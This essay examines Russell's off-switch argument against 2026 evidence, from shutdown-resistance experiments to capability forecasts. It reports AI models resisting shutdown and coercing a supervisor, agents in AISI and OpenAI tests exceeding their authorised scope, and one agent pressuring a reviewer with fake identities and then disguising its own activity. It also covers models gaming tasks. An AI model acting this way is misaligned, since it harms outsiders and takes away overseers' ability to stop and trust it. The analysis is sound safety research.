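*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions the first half of Russell's claim. Staying on may help a machine achieve many of its goals, but it may also conflict with others, such as respecting people's wishes. We can't conclude that the machine will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad focuses mainly on whether machines would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe, which would also frustrate many goals.

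Formal versions of the argument also need extra assumptions. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent its own shutdown. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on working until someone asks it to stop. Thornley's defenders could answer that nobody knows how to make sure a machine cares about being asked, which is roughly the problem Russell started with.

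In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, had language models solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their machine was about to shut down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. The models had a warning, an unfinished task and a way to interfere with the shutdown, so this was a fair test of whether they would act on an incentive to stay on.

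In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's researchers later extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. They weren't disobeying, since their only instruction was to solve the problems.

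Telling the models to allow shutdown greatly reduced resistance in two of the three. When the instruction was in the user's prompt, GPT-5 resisted in 0 per cent of trials and o3 in 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Adding that it should comply even if this interfered with its task only reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, contains the strongest wording, which was that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent with wording like this. Across all the versions that explicitly told models not to interfere, Schlatter and colleagues report rates as high as 97 per cent.

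Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* that the models had conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. When they made the priority clear and told three leading models what complying would involve, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted this more strongly. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think resistance could still return in a modified version of the test or in a large enough sample.

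Their results are good evidence against a survival instinct, but Russell never proposed one. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade attributes the resistance to a drive to complete tasks, which is almost exactly Russell's coffee argument. The two teams therefore disagree more about how worrying the resistance is than about why it happened.

The ease of solving the problem fits Russell's argument less well. In his argument, the machine has a fixed goal and works out for itself that being shut down would stop it from achieving that goal. A language model takes its goal from a prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can add "and let people switch you off". This worked for most models, but Grok 4's 67 per cent shows that it didn't work for all of them, even when the instruction was hard to misread.

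So far, this evidence comes largely from a single kind of task. The independent repetitions include a one-week project simply to reproduce Palisade's set-up, done for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave when people urgently need to stop it. In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to coerce him into cancelling the plan. The stakes were higher in that test, but the set-up was much more contrived.

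### Agents that exceed their authority

Deference includes accepting shutdown, accepting limits, and stopping to ask before exceeding them. Agents have had more trouble accepting limits than accepting shutdown. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was out of scope.

Later that month, AISI had its own incident during a test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on a simulated network for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations:

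| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI has found no resulting harm.

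AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. But other agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

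The agent's response to criticism is more informative than its original plan. When someone publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It treated the objection as an obstacle, as Russell would expect of a machine with a fixed goal, whereas a robot in the off-switch game would have treated it as evidence that its action was harmful.

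No agent resisted when AISI stopped it. AISI terminated all the runs within an hour of its security alert, and it found no attempts to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. But the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the alert didn't come until 28 July. This is closer to Wiener's worry that people will notice too late than to Russell's worry that a machine will stop people from switching it off. In a similar case at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

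To study such behaviour safely, AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated networks before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. In some runs, Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

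On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. In some tests, it carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI also found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The press reports don't give rates for these behaviours, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was.

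Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In the off-switch game, a robot makes this trade-off separately for each action by comparing the possible harm with the value of asking. OpenAI seems instead to have been adjusting a general tendency to persist, and a model persistent enough to fix a difficult bug may also be persistent enough to get past a restriction.

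OpenAI gave up a more capable product because it was worse at deferring, which is also evidence that companies face at least some pressure in the direction Russell wanted. But that pressure came after training had already produced the behaviour.

### Deference as a trained behaviour

Most models defer most of the time. In 112 of the 122 runs in AISI's July test, the model took no unsanctioned action, even under permissive conditions. When given a clear instruction, GPT-5 and o3 almost always allowed shutdown, and Thorstad reads most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 as evidence against widespread resistance. People also routinely switch models off by closing a window or cancelling a job, but this is weak evidence because the model usually has no warning and no way to interfere.

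The companies also train this behaviour directly, through written rules. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down its models. Claude may object openly, but it should prioritize this kind of safety over its other values for now, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

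Anthropic reasons, much as Carey does, that a machine's willingness to accept correction shouldn't depend on its values, because those values may be wrong. In the program's version, the machine defers because of its beliefs about what people want, so an error in those beliefs can stop it from deferring. A trained rule avoids this weakness, but it holds only as far as the training generalises, and AISI's agents had alignment training too.

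Some theorists have tried to build deference more firmly into a machine's design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can switch themselves off or tamper with their own rewards. It proves that no single reward for such an agent to maximise can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment that allows these actions. It instead proposes separate rewards ranked in a strict order, with safety first, so that the task reward decides only between actions that the safety rewards permit.

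Another proposal, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, is to train agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. Thorstad describes one of their small grid puzzles, in which the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button to collect both coins. Cullen's agent presses it only about half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and he doubts it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that agents resist shutdown when it matters.

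Trained deference and calculated deference should respond to different things. In the off-switch game, a robot becomes less willing to wait as it grows more confident or as the person becomes less reliable. The models in the shutdown experiments responded to the wording of their instructions. Adding a sentence about priority reduced Grok 4's resistance from 67 per cent of trials to 2 per cent, although the sentence contained no information about whether finishing the maths problems would do any harm. The DeepMind result with a stated reason could fit either account, since a reason is also evidence about what people want. But telling the models what complying involved worked just as well, and this information only made the instruction clearer.

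### The uncertain machine

The second half of Russell's claim remains untested in products, because no deployed system is known to have explicit uncertainty about its objective.

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, comes closest to a test. It responded to players' corrections in a way that fits the mechanism Russell described, since each correction changed its estimate of the house the player wanted. But it had no off-switch to protect or disable, and a misplaced block does little harm.

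Researchers could give an assistant of this kind a switch that it can bypass and vary how often a simulated person uses the switch by mistake. With the numbers in the subscription example, the assistant should wait for the person until the error rate reaches about 18 per cent and act alone above that. An assistant that waited at every error rate might be safer, but it would be deferring for a reason other than Russell's.

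## Capability from imitation and scale

Russell's proposals for safe AI assume a machine that plans, and his forecasts about the field explain why he expected one. Russell set out most of these forecasts in the third chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019). General-purpose AI means systems that can quickly learn to do well at anything people do well. Building it, he wrote, was "not a matter of spending money on more engineers, more data, and bigger computers". The field first needed new ideas that would give it machines able to:

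- understand language and use common sense
- learn cumulatively, using what they already know to learn more
- discover useful high-level actions for themselves
- manage their own thinking, by choosing which calculations are worth doing

He thought there might be a few more gaps after these, but not many. He was reluctant to give a date but mentioned eighty years as his own rough timeline, longer than most researchers'.

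In the spring of 2022, Russell called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data or computing power would be enough. He also expected the field to move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which developers train one large network to do a whole job, and return within ten years to systems built from separate parts, based on logic and probability. In a July 2024 talk, he agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that language models "may be a detour" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he hadn't changed his mind by early 2026. Sinha's *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* quotes him as putting the chance that the current effort fails for technical reasons at about 75 per cent.

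Rohin Shah had disagreed from the start, since he could imagine learning alone producing powerful AI.

### Learning to read

Russell saw reading as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a machine needs knowledge to understand text and gets most of its knowledge from text. His example was NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University project that read English web pages from 2010 to 2018 and collected more than 120 million beliefs. NELL assigned high confidence to only 3 per cent of them, and people had to keep removing errors, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. In systems like this, each wrong belief tends to cause more misreadings. Russell thought the basic process was sound and that a good deal of hand-coded knowledge would help start it.

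Language models avoided this circularity without the hand-coded knowledge. NELL collected separate beliefs and used them to read more text. In pretraining, a network instead trains on an enormous number of passages and changes only slightly after each batch, so an early mistake has little lasting effect once thousands of later passages contradict it. The network acquires common sense the same way. One of the book's sample questions, from a test for children of about nine, is whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be best for a roller-skating race. A network that has learned that wheels stick in sand will predict text about skating better than one that hasn't, so training pushes networks towards the kind of knowledge Russell thought people might have to supply.

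According to Sinha, Russell now accepts that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could reason about things that clearly weren't in its training data. In 2019, Russell had also suggested a harder test, in which a system would read every available document up to the end of 1973 and assess how the Watergate impeachment process would probably turn out. This test would be hard to run fairly on a present-day model, because its training data includes Nixon's resignation in August 1974. A developer would have to train a new model only on text from before 1974.

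Russell was right about what machines would gain from reading. He wrote that a machine that really understood language could quickly take in human knowledge and skip tens of thousands of years of learning. In the 2022 essay, he added that language understanding might soon improve as much as image recognition had over the previous decade, which would make possible useful personal assistants, good tutoring software, and search engines that answered questions from what they had read. ChatGPT appeared within months, built by a method he had doubted.

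He also doubted that ChatGPT understood what it read. In his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, which CHAI published, he said it might not be consulting a consistent internal model of the world, because it contradicted itself on simple facts and made up references. He called this evidence anecdotal. Good scores on reading tests don't refute him, because a system could get them without such a model.

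### "It cannot be done"

Russell used these words in a passage about LIGO, the observatory that in September 2015 detected gravitational waves from the merger of two black holes. The waves stretched and squeezed space on Earth by about one part in 2.5 sextillion. LIGO's scientists recognised the signal because they had used Einstein's theory to calculate its shape in advance. Russell asked whether a learning system with no prior knowledge could make this discovery from all the sensory data that people have ever experienced. He said it couldn't, and he associated the idea that it could with the "big data, big network" approach to deep learning.

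Russell was talking about raw sensory data here, though out of context this can read as a prediction that large networks would never learn physics. He meant that scientists have access only to what earlier generations wrote down, not to what they saw and felt. Language models learn from the same books and papers, which already contain concepts like mass and charge and the equations that connect them. Their knowledge of physics therefore doesn't refute him, although he seems to have underestimated how much a large network could learn from the written record just by learning to predict it.

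Russell also thought that machines had only rudimentary ways to work out which facts matter to a new problem. Someone predicting traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge knows to consider the day of the week and the baseball schedule, and to ignore colliding black holes. In 2019, people usually had to choose a learning program's inputs. A language model can now suggest sensible inputs by itself, because people have written so much about traffic.

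Cumulative learning also involves adding to what people know, and the most striking evidence of this comes from mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter from late November, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every logical step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

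This is a second-hand account of a very recent claim, so it needs caution. Lean can check that each step follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly states the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds up, a machine has helped extend human knowledge by building on concepts people developed over centuries, which is much of what Russell meant by cumulative learning.

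Russell was also comparing machines with ordinary people, who keep learning all their lives. A deployed model usually loses what it works out in one session unless software saves a note or the developer trains it again. In 2023, he told senators that nobody had even the beginning of an idea how language models could manage a feat like LIGO, the gravitational-wave detector. A proof in Lean doesn't show that they could, because mathematics needs no instruments and software can check the answers, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

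Language models also still need far more data than people do. Russell testified that ChatGPT was trained on several hundred billion words. Someone who read 30,000 words a day for 60 years would read about 660 million, so even 300 billion words is more than 450 times as much. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because people also learn by seeing and touching things, and the model learns about many more subjects than any one person. According to Hindustan Times, Russell thinks that because of this inefficiency, overcoming the remaining problems by brute force would take an astronomical increase in computing power.

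### High-level actions and managing thought

In *Human Compatible*, Russell called the discovery of high-level actions the most important step towards human-level AI. He explained why in an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could think 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about muscle movements. People cope by planning in high-level actions, such as "take the motorway", and working out the details as they go.

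Russell noted that people inherit most of these large steps through language and culture, and language models get them from the same source. A model trained on plenty of travel advice can break "get a visa" down into forms, photographs and an appointment, and agents now do long jobs in much this way. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours, though METR did not consider the measurement robust. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes current models as able to carry out many, but certainly not all, long and complicated tasks without human oversight.

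Russell was asking for more than this. He wanted a robot that started out knowing only that it could send electric currents to its motors, and that discovered for itself that standing up is useful. A language model doesn't have to discover standing up, because its training text mentions it constantly, but its training helps much less with skills that people rarely put into words, such as how hard to grip a towel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which was still a forecast in late November 2026.

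Russell illustrated the problem of managing thought by comparing AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016. AlphaGo repeated one kind of calculation millions or billions of times per move, while Lee probably did no more than a few thousand calculations of many kinds. He could set a goal, look for a way to achieve it, or rule out a whole class of moves that failed to address a threat. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to organise such varied thinking in a machine.

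His 2023 testimony named several limits of language models that are easier to check:

| Limit Russell named in July 2023 | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| They have no memory except the text in front of them | Software saves notes and adds them to later inputs, but the weights stay the same |
| They can't deliberate for long, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers | Models write out their reasoning before they answer |
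| They can't reliably add long numbers | Agents can run a program that adds them |
| They have difficulty devising complex plans | Developers train them on multi-step tasks, and some agents work for hours, with uneven results |

Written reasoning gets around the second limit because the model's own words become part of its input. Each new word requires another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the results of earlier ones. A model that writes 5,000 words before answering has therefore made at least 5,000 passes instead of one.

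This lets a model think for longer but doesn't ensure that it thinks about the right things. GPT-5.4-mini rarely used extra reasoning to consider whether it needed more information, and GPT-6.1 Sol was only slightly better at uncovering useful facts than useless ones. Both models failed to choose the most useful next thought, which is close to what Russell had in mind.

He didn't expect all of these limits to last. He warned senators against complacency because many research groups were looking for ways around the limits. He mentioned Auto-GPT, software that let GPT-4 carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for human input.

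### Understanding people

In one of the book's less prominent forecasts, which matters a great deal to the program, Russell expected machines to take longer to understand people than to acquire most other abilities. He reasoned that people can use their own brains to simulate what someone else feels, such as the pain of hitting a thumb with a hammer. A machine would have to start almost from scratch, with only people's outward behaviour and the scientific literature to go on.

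For language models, the order was closer to the reverse. They can often guess what a person wants from a few sentences, while AI that folds laundry at roughly human speed is still a forecast. Language models learned from outward behaviour that includes novels, diaries and advice columns, in which people describe their inner lives at length.

This should make it easier to build the assistant Russell wanted, because he thought learning preferences would be hard. But it could also weaken his argument about deference. In the off-switch game, a machine waits for a person because it is unsure what they want, so a machine that already predicts people well, or believes it does, has less reason to wait. The robot in the assistance game starts ignorant of what its user wants and becomes confident by serving them, whereas a robot built from a language model might be fairly confident from the start.

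### Scale or new ideas

The companies scaled their models by training larger networks on more data with more computing power. They also added human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, tools and, in mathematics, formal proof checkers. Russell's defenders can argue that these additions are some of the ideas he said were missing.

None of these methods is a breakthrough by the rough test of whether it already existed in outline when Russell wrote. His testimony traces language models to the mathematician Andrey Markov in 1913, and reinforcement learning to a draughts program shown on television in 1956. The 2022 essay dates automated logical reasoning to around 1960. But Russell wrote in 2019 that the ability to discover high-level actions could arrive at any moment if someone combined existing ideas in the right way. If a new combination counts as a breakthrough, reasoning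 models are a good candidate, but if every useful combination counts, the forecast can hardly fail.

Russell's descriptions of these systems vary. In February 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that reasoning models combine a language model with classical algorithms that search systematically through steps of thought. That would be a partial return to the older methods he favours. But around the same time, according to Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, he said the field was "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits, his term for neural networks. The second description seems closer to how most reasoning models work, since the network writes the reasoning itself without needing a separate program to search through the steps.

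His forecast of a swing back to logic and probability therefore hasn't come true yet, but its deadline is about 2032. He gave six reasons for it, including deep learning's need for data and the advantages of being able to analyse what a system knows. In the getAbstract interview, he suggested that the next big wave could be probabilistic programming, in which programmers write a model of the world and general-purpose software calculates the probabilities. Several well-known researchers have left the leading AI companies to look for alternatives, and Transformer lists neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, among the approaches they favour.

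Proofs in Lean are perhaps the best example so far of the combination Russell predicted, although the parts have different roles from the ones he expected. In 2022 he expected logic and probability to form the core of a system, and deep learning to connect it to raw perceptual data such as images. In a Lean proof, the network generates the ideas and the logical software checks them. In his 2024 talk, Russell also proposed "formal oracles", a safe form of AI that would only choose the next valid step in a proof. A language model that writes Lean does similar work, but it isn't restricted to proofs and can also send emails and run code.

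Experts still disagree about how far scale alone can go. In the same talk, Russell said that Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, thinks the field already has the basic template for AGI, much as the Wright brothers had one for the aeroplane. Transformer reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, but it quotes LeCun as saying, before he left Meta in 2025, that scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thinks models a hundred times larger would be better but not transformed.

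All of them can accept that current models are impressive, since the disagreement is about whether the same methods will keep working. Russell goes further and argues that the industry has already reached diminishing returns, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account. Progress can also be uneven. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early December, is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, though this is one reviewer's impression.

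Results from new models can't easily settle the dispute, because companies change the scale and the method together. If a model uses ten times its predecessor's computing power and a new kind of training, and scores twice as high, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. A clean test of Russell's claim would require building a much larger model using only old methods, which no company has much commercial reason to do.

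Forecasters who expect rapid progress disagree mainly about how soon it will come. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert in an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well within the eighty years Russell mentioned in 2019.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

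How developers reached this level of capability matters to the program because it bears on where a machine's goals come from. In the 2022 essay, Russell predicted that machines would take control while pursuing fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". He saw no need to suppose that they would develop objectives of their own. His account doesn't describe a pretrained network very well, because training rewards only accurate prediction and no developer has specified anything for the network to bring about in the world.

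By April 2023, Russell had a different account of the danger. New Savanna's *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023) transcribes part of a talk in which he distinguished two kinds of goal. A common goal, such as getting a wall painted, is met for everyone, no matter who achieves it, while an indexical goal depends on who has it. If a robot learns from Russell's behaviour that he likes coffee, he wants it to make him a cup, not drink one itself. He said human writing is full of indexical goals, including the desire for power, and that a machine that learned to imitate people might pursue such goals for itself.

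His Senate testimony explained how this might happen. Writers choose their words to achieve something, such as making a sale or winning an election. A network that imitates them may learn each goal as a "mode" of writing, much as it learns separate languages from mixed text, and something in a conversation may then activate it. His example was Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages telling a journalist to leave his wife. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he added that nobody can determine what these goals are or when they might be activated.

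This is quite different from how the program's own machine would learn from people. In getAbstract's interview, Russell described an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. An imitator would learn from him to demand bribes, but the program's machine would conclude that he badly wants his children to have an education, and would look for a way to help him without hurting anyone else. Russell said such a machine needn't pick up the vices of the people it studies, "any more than criminologists become criminals".

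In 2024, Russell based the claim on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. He argued that if the people who produced the data had goals, the simplest successful imitator will probably contain something similar. Suppose, for example, that half of all letters come from people selling something, who end with an offer 80 per cent of the time, and that nobody else ends with one. A network that ignores the writer's goal can do no better than give an offer a 40 per cent probability in every letter, for an average loss of about 0.67. A network that can tell who is selling gets the loss down to about 0.25, so training will favour it.

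The example shows only that the network will represent writers' goals, not that it will have them. The second network writes a sales letter when the text so far looks like one, and an ordinary letter when it doesn't. Russell partly accepts this, since he says a model may argue to one user that global warming is a serious threat and to another that it is a hoax. His stronger claim requires a model to pursue a goal for itself even when nothing in the text calls for it. The Sydney conversation can't show this, because a model only continuing what looked like a love story might have written the same thing.

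Experiments designed for other purposes provide some indirect evidence. Staying alive is probably the most common indexical goal in human writing, yet the models in Google DeepMind's tests accepted shutdown even when told that a more capable system would replace them. But these models had also received a lot of further training, which may have suppressed a goal they learned in pretraining.

The Minecraft models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate human builders are a purer case of imitation. They moved realistically but built too slowly, so they copied what goal-driven people did without pursuing the goal as effectively. But they were small models in a simple game, and a much larger network might copy more of the planning.

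Models gamed their tasks more after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the scores developers chose contributed to the gaming, which fits Russell's 2022 account better than his later one. But the increase was smallest for the model that had learned to imitate other models' reasoning before reinforcement learning. That model may have picked up part of the tendency by imitation, which would slightly support Russell's later view.

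A more direct experiment would train two networks on the same text, except that one network's copy would omit every passage in which people pursue a particular goal, such as getting promoted. Researchers could then have both networks work as agents on tasks that let them pursue that goal at a user's expense, with nothing in the prompt to suggest it.

If imitation does give models goals, a better reward may not remove them, because the network will already have them before reinforcement learning starts. The same problem would arise if someone trained a language model in an assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest. The game would reward the model for serving the user, but the model might already have other goals from pretraining.
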